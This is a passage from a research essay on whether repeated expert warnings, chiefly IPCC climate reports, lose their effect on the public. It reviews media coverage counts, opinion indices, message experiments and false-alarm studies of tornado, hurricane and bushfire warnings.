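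Coverage of the 2022 mitigation report focused more on solutions than earlier coverage had. *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to 'solutions-based reporting'* (Keating, 2025) describes a study in which Wetts, Painter and Loy checked 66 articles from British and American news websites for 12 messages that the IPCC had promoted. Of these articles, 70% mentioned that options exist to reduce emissions, 67% the need for a major shift to renewable energy, and 63% the need for a substantial cut in fossil fuels. Earlier research had found that settled science and political struggle dominated coverage of the 2014 mitigation report. Both reports dealt with mitigation, so the subject alone cannot explain the change.

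The IPCC's publicity may account for part of the change in coverage. Its press materials stressed solutions, and journalists seldom departed from them. The IPCC's communications manager for the report told Keating that it was hard to say how much publicity contributed, because the scope of the reports and climate journalism in general had both changed since 2014.

Social media users took much less notice of the IPCC's messages. Of 56 popular posts on Facebook and Twitter, 60% contained themes that matched none of those messages, and about half mentioned no solution. Many dwelt on the scale of the threat and on hopelessness. In Witte's model, how people respond to a threat depends partly on whether they also hear about solutions. American television gave more than two hours to the report on the threat and 16 minutes to the one on solutions.

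### The decline since 2021

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder has the longest global series on climate coverage, starting in 2004. It now covers 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets in 59 countries, and generally counts items that contain "climate change" or "global warming". When the August 2021 report came out, newspaper coverage rose only 6.5% from July, though radio coverage rose 53% (MeCCO, 2021). In October, as the Glasgow summit approached, newspaper coverage rose 22% from the previous month, according to MeCCO's *The sobering realization that we're going completely in the wrong direction* (2021).

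Climate coverage in MeCCO's 22-year series was highest in 2021, followed by 2022 and 2023. *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) reports that coverage in 2025 ranked tenth, 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021. The IPCC published no new assessment report in 2024 or 2025, so the latest fall cannot be a reaction to one.

In January 2026 the New York Times published 221 articles that mentioned global warming, according to Grist's *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It*. That was 66% fewer than its peak of 646 in October 2021. The comparison overstates the underlying decline, because October 2021 was the month before most of the Glasgow climate summit took place.

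MeCCO's figures need similar caution. Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, notes that they are raw counts, so they fall if a newspaper publishes fewer articles overall. Journalists may also have changed their vocabulary. British articles about "net zero", for example, do not always mention climate change. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the MeCCO group, found that adding terms such as "climate crisis" and "greenhouse gases" changed the Spanish count by 11.9%. The pandemic had also delayed the Glasgow summit by a year, and pent-up interest may have made the 2021 peak unusually high.

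In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, MeCCO leader Max Boykoff blames the drop on newsroom cuts, competition from news about the Trump administration, and journalists' reluctance to link disasters to a politically divisive subject. He adds that editors may sense readers are tired of climate change.

Recent layoffs of climate journalists can explain only the latest part of the decline in coverage, which began years earlier. Grist reports that CBS laid off most of its climate team after a new editor-in-chief arrived in October 2025, and that the Washington Post dismissed more than a dozen climate reporters and editors in early 2026.

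Political events are better timed for news coverage than climate reports. The UN held a climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, and the Trump administration sent no representatives. Five leading American newspapers published 362 climate articles that month, fewer than in any other month of the year except May, while global coverage rose slightly. Mooney, whom MeCCO quotes on these figures, nevertheless thinks that "there is just fatigue" after so little progress. This is his impression, and he has no data on readers.

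Regional differences also point towards local causes. When Mooney first examined the data in 2025, coverage had fallen since Glasgow in North America and Europe but showed no similar pattern in Africa, Asia or Latin America. By the end of the year it was below its 2024 level everywhere, though the fall was smaller in Asia, Latin America and Oceania. If editors had simply tired of repeated IPCC reports, coverage would probably have fallen more evenly, since every region received the same reports.

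### Why a count of articles cannot measure readers' interest

Editors decide how many articles to publish, and they may know little about what readers want. Coverage will fall if readers lose interest and editors respond, but it can also fall while readers remain just as interested, because an owner closes the climate desk or an editor wrongly believes readers are tired of the subject. Mark Hertsgaard, who runs a group that promotes climate journalism, told Grist that ratings improved at the French public broadcaster France Télévisions after it added climate change to its weather forecasts. He has an interest in the argument, and one broadcaster proves little, but the case shows why editors' decisions are not a reliable measure of demand.

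The size of the audience also matters. Fifty articles with 20,000 readers each are read as many times in total as 100 articles with 10,000 readers each. Hope points out that in April 2014 the Guardian, Times and Daily Telegraph published more than half of British climate articles, but the Daily Mail, which was usually more sceptical, had the highest circulation.

The share of Americans who said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35% in 2022 to 17% by December 2025, according to survey data from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication reported by Grist. The program's director says the number of people worried about climate change has hardly changed.

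That figure may have halved because coverage fell, so the drop does not show that people stopped listening. Someone may hear less about the climate because there are fewer stories or because they skip the ones that remain, and would give the same answer in either case. Researchers would need to know how many people saw a headline about an IPCC report and how many of them read the story. If the share who read it fell from one report to the next while editors gave the stories similar prominence, that would be better evidence of fatigue than any count of articles.

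## Public concern measured across years of reports

Pollsters ask people directly about climate change, but at irregular intervals and in different words. One asks whether people worry about it, and another asks whether it is a serious problem. As a result, few questions are repeated often enough for researchers to compare the answers with the dates of IPCC reports.

The political scientist James Stimson devised a way to combine polls that ask different questions. His method tracks changes in the answers to each question and ignores differences in level between questions. Suppose the share of people who worry a great deal rises from 30% to 33% over two quarters, while the share who see a serious problem, measured by another question, rises from 60% to 66%. Both shares rose by a tenth, so the combined index does too. The method gives more weight to questions whose answers change in step with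 the others.

### American concern from 2002 to 2010

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, used Stimson's method to build a quarterly index of American concern from 74 surveys. According to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the surveys covered 14 questions, six polling organisations and 84,086 respondents. The index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. After a brief rise in spring 2009, it returned to its earlier level.

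The team then used regression to relate the index to five groups of possible causes: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy, and "elite cues" (signals from politicians about what to think). They also controlled for unemployment, economic output, the oil price and American war deaths.

The paper measured scientific information in three ways, according to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013): the number of climate articles in the journal *Science*, the number of climate stories in 15 popular science magazines, and the release of major assessments. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) describes a slight effect from major reports and popular magazine articles, and none from routine research. Brulle made a stronger claim on American television that October, saying there was no statistical relationship between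 information and concern. The written summary is the better guide to assessments because it separates them from journal articles that the public never reads.

Politics had a much larger effect. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* quotes the paper's finding that the strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress in favour of action, which raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills, which lowered it. The economy had the next largest effect. News coverage also raised concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on the national level of concern.

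The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but the team listed about 18 measures, and nine years contain only 36 quarters. With so few observations, some of those measures will fit by chance.

Brulle and colleagues also tried adding the previous quarter's concern to the model, in case effects carried over. With this term included, none of the other causes was statistically significant. They left it out of their published models, citing statistical research on how such a term can hide real effects. The choice is defensible, but the ranking of politics above science depends on it.

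### Later studies and the division between parties

Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the analysis to 2013. Their method allows for indirect effects, such as a politician's speech raising news coverage, which in turn raises concern. Elite cues, advocacy and the economy again affected concern. Extreme weather did too, contrary to the earlier result, but scientific information had no effect. They caution that 52 quarters are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

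A national average of public concern can hide opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. By 2016, the figures were 84% and 40%. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017), in *The great divide*, therefore built a separate index for each party from 145 polls taken between 2001 and 2014. Their analysis included a separate variable for the release of major reports, such as an IPCC assessment or the US National Climate Assessment.

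The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the change in concern, in standard deviations (a common measure of spread), when the cause changed by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Possible cause | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a major climate report | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Climate stories in popular science magazines | 0.42* | −0.01 |
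| Climate stories in the New York Times | 0.59* | 0.11 |
| Economic output | 0.68* | −0.13 |
| Unemployment | −0.13 | −0.63* |

Carmichael and colleagues expected reports to raise concern among Democrats and lower it among Republicans, but found neither effect. They suggest that people find the reports hard to understand and rely on journalists' versions instead. They did not have enough data to test all the causes in one model, so the figures come from several and can be compared only roughly.

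Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans grew more sceptical of climate change because Democratic leaders took up the cause, rather than because Republican leaders told them to be sceptical. They combined nearly 200 polls into measures of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track what politicians said in the news. Party leaders' statements, especially those of Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

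This seems to conflict with the 2012 finding that Democratic statements raised concern. Both can be true if the statements worried Democrats more than they put off Republicans. The two teams also measured different things, since people can accept climate science without worrying much about the climate.

When polls and news coverage move together, it is unclear which changed first, so Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Because the experimenters chose who saw a party's position, a recession or a hot summer could not explain differences between the groups. Merkley and Stecula interpret the polls and the experiment together as evidence that people react against the other party's leaders. But Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of voters, and the cues in the experiment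 may have been stronger than any in a newspaper.

Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, questions party-cue experiments in general because real news stories contain more information about policy, and vaguer signals about where the parties stand, than the texts researchers usually write. He tested party cues using a sample of 70 real articles, and *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of his study, reports that most people barely changed their views on policy. He studied reactions to news articles, but the climate series cover years of party conflict, over which small effects could still have accumulated.

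### Why a weak statistical effect does not settle the matter

The conclusion that reports do not matter rests on very few reports. Between 2002 and 2010 the IPCC completed only one full assessment, publishing all its volumes in 2007. Public concern peaked that year, but in the same year Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards, and prominent Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills. Because these events coincided only once, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

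Quarterly figures can also miss a brief effect. The IPCC released its report on climate impacts on 31 March 2014, the last day of a quarter. If researchers assign that release to the first quarter, almost every poll they compare it with came before the report. A three-month average would also hide a rise that lasted three weeks.

The study by party has a further limitation. Carmichael and colleagues analysed changes from one quarter to the next, which is a standard precaution when series drift over time. Their variable for reports was 1 in a quarter with a release and 0 otherwise. Converted into changes, a single release becomes +1 in its own quarter and −1 in the next, which amounts to assuming that any gain in concern disappears after three months. Suppose a report in fact raised concern by 2 points for good. Concern would change by +2 and then by 0, and the best-fitting estimate would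 be

(2 × 1 + 0 × (−1)) / (1² + (−1)²) = 1 point,

or half the true effect.

The estimates are also imprecise. With 54 quarters of data, the margin of error around the Democratic figure of 0.05 is about 0.26 by a standard approximation. The true value could be slightly negative or as high as 0.3, which would be a moderate effect.

Reports may also affect public concern through politicians and journalists. Suppose an IPCC report leads Democrats to issue more statements, and the statements raise concern by 2 points. A model that includes both the report and the statements will show a 2-point effect for the statements and none for the report. Leaving the statements out would include those 2 points in the report's effect, but it could also overstate that effect in other cases, because Democrats might have issued the statements anyway before a vote in Congress.

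This objection is strong against the 2012 study but much weaker against the study by party. The party study's model of reports included only one other variable, coverage in popular science magazines. If a report had raised concern through television or Congress within the same quarter, the effect should have appeared in the estimate for reports, and it did not. Reports may still have had an effect too brief, slow or small to detect in 54 quarters of data, so the models are better evidence against a large, immediate rise in concern after each report than against any effect at all.

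### Surveys around individual reports

Surveys taken just before and after a release would avoid some of these problems, but good ones are scarce. In Britain, the IPCC report of September 2013 was followed by a dispute over a claim that temperatures had barely risen for 15 years. YouGov's *Trust in climate scientists has recovered since controversies last year* (2014) reports that trust had recovered by the next IPCC release, in spring 2014, and that belief in climate change had stayed constant throughout. Trust in scientists can evidently change in response to an argument about a report without a change in belief. YouGov had no comparison group that missed the news, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of the reports themselves.

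The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, published in October 2018, is the best-studied single release. Less than two weeks later, on 18 and 19 October, Morning Consult polled 1,968 registered American voters. In its *UN report prompts increased climate concern among nearly half of voters*, 47% said the report had made them more concerned, 37% reported no change and 5% less concern. Those reporting more concern included 68% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 28% of Republicans.

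These are people's own accounts of how their minds changed, and such accounts are unreliable. Someone who was already very worried may answer "more concerned" just to show that they are worried. A better survey would have asked the same people in September and again in late October how worried they were, without mentioning the report.

The Norwegian study *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming* (Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm, 2020) used a nationally representative sample. It found that people who had come across the report saw climate change as a greater threat and were more concerned about it than people who had not. The link was weaker among people on the political right, and on the far right exposure was not linked to concern. *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report* (2023) linked having heard of the report to support for climate protests and policies.

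People who already care about the climate are more likely to notice a report, so neither Norwegian result shows that the report changed anyone's mind. But there was no sign that right-leaning Norwegians who encountered the report became less concerned than those who had not. A hostile reaction to expert warnings therefore seems more likely to depend on a country's party politics than to be a general response.

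### Whether concern fell as reports accumulated

The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Columbia Climate School's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change*. The decline looked like fatigue at the time, and a researcher whose data ended in 2010 could have concluded that the IPCC's fourth assessment had caused it.

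Public concern later recovered while the reports continued. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap* cites Pew surveys in 23 countries, where the median share of people who called climate change a major threat rose from 56% in 2013 to 67% in 2018. The IPCC published the 1.5°C report and most of its fifth assessment in those years. In the United States, 73% of people said in 2020 that global warming was happening, ten percentage points more than in 2015.

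A national average can rise simply because younger people replace older ones. Panel studies rule this out by questioning the same people repeatedly. In New Zealand, *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap* found that belief in climate change grew at similar rates among young and old over a decade. *The public's belief in climate change and its human cause are increasing* had already found a rise over a shorter period in the same survey. If repeated warnings generally led people to stop believing them, the survey should have shown a decline.

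But they do not rule out habituation. Each report could have had less effect than the one before while heatwaves, protests or politicians raised concern. Experience of the weather may also matter more to individuals than the American models suggest, since a local flood can change minds nearby without changing the national average. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026), based on its World Risk Poll, concludes from earlier rounds of the poll that opinion reflects daily experience of risk as well as scientific evidence.

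Another explanation for the decline after 2007 is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat displaces an old one. The financial crisis fits this idea, and Carmichael and colleagues found that Republicans' concern about the climate fell when unemployment rose. But people might also have turned against climate policy because they thought they could no longer afford it, and then played down the problem. War deaths should also have displaced concern about the climate, but they had no significant effect in either party.

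## Experiments and field studies of repeated messages and false alarms

Experiments can help show how a person who read one warning responds to the next, which a national poll cannot show. Experimenters randomly assign what people read, then question the same people again later. Tornado and fire warnings offer another kind of evidence because they come often and people learn within hours or days whether the danger arrived.

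### A gain in belief that soon fades

Nyhan, Porter and Wood, in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), approximated the experience of reading newspapers after an IPCC report. They surveyed the same Americans four times. In the second and third surveys, participants read randomly assigned articles: coverage of climate science, opinion pieces by sceptics, coverage of the political conflict over the climate, or articles on other subjects. The climate articles came from the debate that followed a 2018 IPCC report. The fourth survey had 2,898 participants.

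Right after reading the science coverage, people had more accurate beliefs about climate change and supported government action more. Republicans and people who had rejected the idea that humans are warming the climate also moved in this direction. The gains in accuracy and support had largely disappeared by the later surveys.

Opinion pieces by sceptics also reduced the gains from science coverage. In George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022), Porter describes these gains as "all but eliminated" once people read articles that cast doubt on the science. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after reading them.

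Coverage of conflict between the parties did no such damage. Learning that Republicans and Democrats disagree about the climate gives a reader no new information about the science, whereas a sceptical column offers reasons to doubt it. Most American readers already knew where the parties stood, so the result may not count against the idea that party signals drive climate opinion.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an earlier American experiment, with 2,167 participants, that found a similar effect of opposing content. People who read about the scientific consensus raised their estimate of how many experts agree by about 20 percentage points, but this gain disappeared among those who also read misinformation denying the consensus. Misinformation alone lowered the estimate by 9 points. Warning people in advance about politically motivated misinformation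 helped protect the gain.

Sceptics comment on every IPCC report, so an experiment in which people read only an article about the science will overstate that article's effect in ordinary life.

### Why fading beliefs are not proof of habituation

Nyhan and colleagues could observe decay directly because they questioned the same people again after a gap. Their central findings concern how long a gain lasts and what removes it. Whether people respond less to a second article than to a first is a separate matter, and testing it requires four groups. One reads a science article in both rounds, one only in the first, one only in the second, and one in neither. Habituation is then the difference between two effects, both measured after the second round:

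(both articles − first only) − (second only − neither).

A negative result means the second article had less effect on people who had already read one. Decay of the first article's effect cancels out because it is the same in the "both articles" and "first only" groups.

Detecting habituation to repeated messages can require very large samples. Suppose one message raises worry by 0.06 standard deviations, about what climate experiments find, and a second raises it by only 0.03 among people who have seen the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 4,400 people in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting the drop from 0.06 to 0.03, they need about 35,000 in each of four groups, or 140,000 in all. An experiment with a few thousand people that finds no habituation in worry is therefore very weak evidence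 that none exists.

Larger effects are easier to study. If a first message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and a second raised them by half as much, about 2,300 people would be enough to detect the difference. Habituation is therefore easiest to test on these estimates, which matter little to policy.

### What repetition does to memory and belief

Repeating a message can restore some of the effect it loses over time. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, researchers gave people a text meant to protect them against a misleading petition, which suggests that scientists disagree about human-caused warming. Some people read the text again about 10 days later. The researchers showed the petition to different groups immediately, after about 10 days or after about 30 days, and asked what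 share of experts agree that humans are causing warming. They predicted that a second reading would strengthen the protection and slow its decay. Across the whole series of experiments, reminders that refreshed people's memory made the protection last longer.

The finding makes it less plausible that people stop paying attention to a message merely because they have seen it before. But the text was a defence against misinformation rather than a warning of danger, and ten days is much shorter than the years between IPCC assessments.

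Psychologists have long known that people also tend to rate a statement as more accurate when they see it a second time. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested this with claims about the climate in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. People who accepted climate science were more inclined to believe claims that fitted their views, but repetition raised the perceived truth of scientific and sceptical claims by similar amounts.

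A series of reports could gain credibility through repetition, because its main findings reappear in every edition. Sceptics' objections could gain credibility too, since they are also repeated, often in the same news stories. Repetition can also make a claim easier to believe while weakening people's reaction to it. Most smokers, for example, accept that smoking causes cancer but no longer react to the warning on the packet. A survey that measures only belief would miss this habituation.

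### What messages about scientific agreement change

The climate message that experimenters have tested by far the most is that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Like the IPCC's headline sentence on human responsibility, it tells the public how sure the experts are.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) assigned 10,527 people to three groups of about 3,500. One group read the 97% message, another read the same message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts agree climate change is a crisis, and a control group read neither. The table gives the difference between each message group and the control group in standard deviations. A difference of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. For a difference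 of 0.05, the figure is 52%.

| Outcome | 97% message | 97% message with "crisis" added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement on human-caused climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

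The message had a large effect on people's beliefs about the fact it stated but almost none on their support for public action. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any effect on that support. In their main analysis, they found moderate evidence of a small effect on worry, although the margin of error around the estimate of 0.05 includes zero.

The participants were volunteers rather than representative samples. About 68% had a university degree, and the number of participants per country ranged from 9 in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Before they read anything, their average estimate of scientific agreement was around 85%, and many were already close to the correct figure. A less informed public might have changed its estimates more.

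Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, fit this pattern. According to Većkalov and colleagues, they estimated effects of 0.56 standard deviations on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on personal belief and worry. One covered a broader range of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action. Most of the experiments took place in the United States.

Rode (2021) presented the scientific consensus on climate change in a news article rather than a one-sentence message. Readers revised their view of what scientists think but not their other attitudes to the climate. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, information about the consensus changed beliefs briefly but did not make people more favourable to climate policy or more willing to give real money to climate causes. Many recipients doubted that the information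 described scientists' views correctly.

Ordinary news stories may persuade people more than a bare statistic does on some points. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* analysed 935 responses from climate sceptics who read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two control articles. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. They raised an index combining beliefs, policy support, actions and donations by only 0.07, mostly through the change in beliefs.

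In the 27-country study, the consensus message did more to correct the estimates of people who had not seen it before, which looks like habituation. Većkalov and colleagues controlled for each person's initial estimate, but they did not assign who was familiar with the message, and people who already knew it may have differed in other ways. Their estimates also had less room to rise, since someone who already puts agreement at 95% can move up only two points before matching the 97% agreement among scientists.

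People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists did not reject the message. If anything, their estimates moved more than other people's, apparently because they started further from the true figure. As in the Norwegian surveys on the 1.5°C report, there was no sign of a general hostile reaction to expert findings.

### Stronger claims and frightening messages

Adding the "crisis" claim to the 97% message is a small test of escalation, since it puts a stronger claim on top of an established one. The addition made people more confident in their answers about what scientists think, but no more worried or supportive of public action than the 97% message alone did.

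Većkalov and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants had already guessed that about 84% of experts saw a crisis, so they learned little from the true figure of 88%. And 88% may have seemed less impressive than 97%, because it implies that one expert in eight disagrees. Under either explanation, firmer wording in a series of reports adds little when the audience already assumes experts think that way, though it could still matter when a report contradicts what people assume. The experiment tested only a single extra statement, while a new IPCC volume brings pictures, interviews and political reactions.

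A much larger project compared very different kinds of messages. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes the data, which 258 researchers collected in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023 and which cover 59,508 people after exclusions. Experts proposed the 11 interventions, which included reading about scientific agreement, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, and a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of climate change.

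Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, found that no intervention was best at everything:

- Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, when the message made the problem seem close in place and time.
- Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, after people wrote the letter.
- Willingness to share climate information on social media rose most, by 12.1%, after the gloomy message.
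- No intervention made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

The effects were small and mostly confined to people who were not climate sceptics. Effort on the tree task may have fallen simply because people had just spent several minutes reading or writing and were ready to stop.

The gloomy message was the most effective at spreading information, which may help explain why journalists and social media users dwell on the threat. Wide sharing could bring a frightening report to more people without increasing their support for a policy. The experiment is only partial evidence about Witte's model, in which fear without a remedy leads to avoidance, because it measured the effect of a single exposure and people who share bad news are not avoiding the subject.

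### False alarms in the laboratory

Most climate messages describe a lasting condition, so experiments on them cannot show what happens when people are warned of an event that does not occur. Psychologists have studied such false alarms using threats they can cancel.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early experiments on false alarms and collected them in his 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. Their heart rate and other signs of fear rose less the second time. This might be because they no longer believed the threat or because they had got used to the laboratory, and a pulse reading cannot distinguish between these explanations.

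LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured decisions rather than fear. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer. They received a large penalty if they left the roads untreated on a freezing night. The experimenters controlled each participant's exposure to false alarms by changing how often the computer recommended salt on nights that turned out mild.

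People who received more false alarms trusted weather advice less and followed it less often. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and that the effect was moderate. Slightly reducing false alarms did not noticeably improve people's decisions, but telling them the probability of freezing did, and it also made them more likely to follow the advice.

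An example shows why stating a probability is useful. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and ice on untreated roads costs $5,000. On a night with a 25% chance of ice, doing nothing costs an average of $1,250, so the town should salt. But no ice will form on three out of four such nights, so advice that is right on average will usually look wrong. A forecaster who waited for a 50% chance would cause fewer false alarms but cost the town more, since leaving the roads untreated on nights with a 40% chance would cost an average of $2,000. Drivers who hear only "salt the roads" may feel misled when the night is mild, but they have no reason to if they were told the chance of ice was 25%.

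Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* explains that designers of warning systems face this trade-off between too many alarms and too few. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the cry wolf effect, told the magazine that warnings people act on become more important as the climate changes. The article also mentions that people in Texas received three alerts in 2021 about Chucky, a murderous doll from a film series. Such an absurd mistake may do less harm than a plausible false alarm, because nobody takes it as evidence of how well forecasters judge storms.

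### Tornadoes, hurricanes and bushfires

Tornado warnings provide a harder test than laboratory studies, where the penalties are small and participants know they are in an experiment. By some estimates, about three in four American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado, a share that forecasters call the false alarm ratio.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other measured factors held constant. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a decline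 in the national ratio over those years reduced expected deaths by 4% to 11%.

Deaths and injuries are the outcomes that matter most, but Simmons and Sutter used them to infer whether people had ignored sirens and did not observe this directly. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the regression did not capture, such as how easily people can reach a solid shelter or how many tornadoes strike at night.

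The sociologist Joseph Trainor and colleagues asked residents how often they thought local tornado warnings were false and what they had done when warned, then compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but their estimates of how often warnings were false were no higher than those of people elsewhere. Family circumstances and having a plan also affected what people did.

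If false alarms worked by making people judge the forecasters unreliable, residents' estimates of the false alarm ratio should have tracked the actual ratio. People may instead learn from experience without counting false alarms, as a driver slows at a dangerous bend without knowing its accident rate. Or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both the warnings and the response.

Trainor and colleagues also found that residents disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down 15 miles away, forecasters can count the warning as correct, but a resident who saw only rain may remember it as a false alarm and a neighbour may remember a near miss. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) covers both experiences and advises agencies to be open about their decisions, which can reduce scepticism. It also reports that warnings for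 hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance.

Hurricane research is more reassuring. In 1996 officials twice told residents of the South Carolina coast to evacuate before storms that came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and found that the first false alarm had played little part in decisions about the second storm. Residents could follow both storms on television and see how close they had come.

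Australian bushfire warnings are the closest example of warnings repeated without an event, because agencies may warn all summer about a fire that never reaches a particular town. Brenda Mackie, who studied residents of fire-prone areas, found that "warning fatigue" was highest at the start of the season. This does not fit the idea that people tire with each message, which would make fatigue highest at the end. Residents may have still been fatigued from earlier years, or real smoke and nearby fires may have renewed their attention during the summer.

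Officials' fear of fatigue can also change the warnings they issue. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, describes agencies that want to avoid causing panic but also risk leaving people unprepared. They may play down a danger or delay a warning because they worry the public will tire of hearing it. If fatigue is weaker than officials suppose, that caution could lead to more deaths than repeated warnings would.

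### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, including a weaker pulse, lower trust, a decision not to salt a road, and a death in a tornado. A change in one of these doesn't necessarily lead to a change in another. For example, someone may trust forecasters less but still go to the basement because doing so is quick and easy.

The burden of responding probably explains some of the remaining difference, since an evacuation can mean lost wages, a hotel bill and an unguarded house. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), residents who had not evacuated cited expense, dangerous roads, inconvenience and fear of looting. False alarms cannot reduce evacuation among people who would have stayed anyway.

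The rate of false alarms and the number people experience also matter. Participants in the road-salting experiment experienced many false alarms in one sitting and saw the result each time, while the South Carolina residents experienced two in one summer. In the laboratory, a small change in the rate made no clear difference, so a comparison between places with similar rates may show no effect while a comparison across the whole United States shows a large one.

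False alarms appear to reduce protective action when they are frequent, unexplained and burdensome to obey. The tornado results are the best evidence that the effect can be serious outside a laboratory, although they are based on comparisons between places. The hurricane and bushfire studies give good reason to doubt that every unfulfilled warning makes the next one less effective.

### How far the findings apply to expert assessments

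A tornado warning expires within the hour, but most IPCC projections run for decades, so people will see them as false alarms only if they think a date has passed. Journalists sometimes give them such a date. After the 1.5°C report of 2018, newspapers announced that the world had 12 years left to prevent catastrophe. The IPCC had estimated that emissions would need to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. Readers who remember the headline may conclude in 2031, if they see no catastrophe, that the scientists were wrong.

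It is unclear which source loses trust in such a case. Participants in the road-salting experiment knew exactly where their advice came from, but someone who heard the 12-year claim from a campaigner or television presenter might blame that person, the IPCC or scientists in general.

Most people never read an expert assessment, while every participant in a message experiment is given the text. Suppose a fifth of adults read a news story about a new assessment, and their worry rises by 0.05 standard deviations. Average national worry then rises by 0.01 standard deviations. The sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three times as large. The small effects found in experiments are therefore compatible with opinion studies that detect no effect of reports.

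Slow harms give people confusing feedback. A heatwave may seem to confirm a climate report and a cold winter may seem to refute it, though neither is much evidence about the trend. An unprecedented harm may give no feedback until it happens. A resident of Oklahoma has seen tornadoes and knows what a correct warning looks like. Nobody has comparable experience of a collapse in Atlantic currents or of the worst accidents that AI researchers describe, so people have little basis of their own for judging the experts.

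Researchers can also observe whether a household took shelter from a tornado, but the public responds to an assessment mainly by supporting or opposing a policy, the outcome that single messages changed least. None of these experiments tested the officials and negotiators who work on assessments for years, and who may react quite differently.

The benefit of stating a probability, as the IPCC often does, should carry over to recurring expert assessments better than most of these findings, because it comes from telling people how likely an event is and that it may not happen. But participants in the road-salting experiment could check the stated chance of ice against the outcome night after night, whereas someone who has followed the IPCC since 1990 has seen only six assessments.

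## Case histories of ozone, acid rain and climate assessments

Ministers and treaty negotiators rarely take part in experiments, so political scientists and historians study them through case histories, which trace a report or series of reports from the scientists who wrote it to the people who used it.

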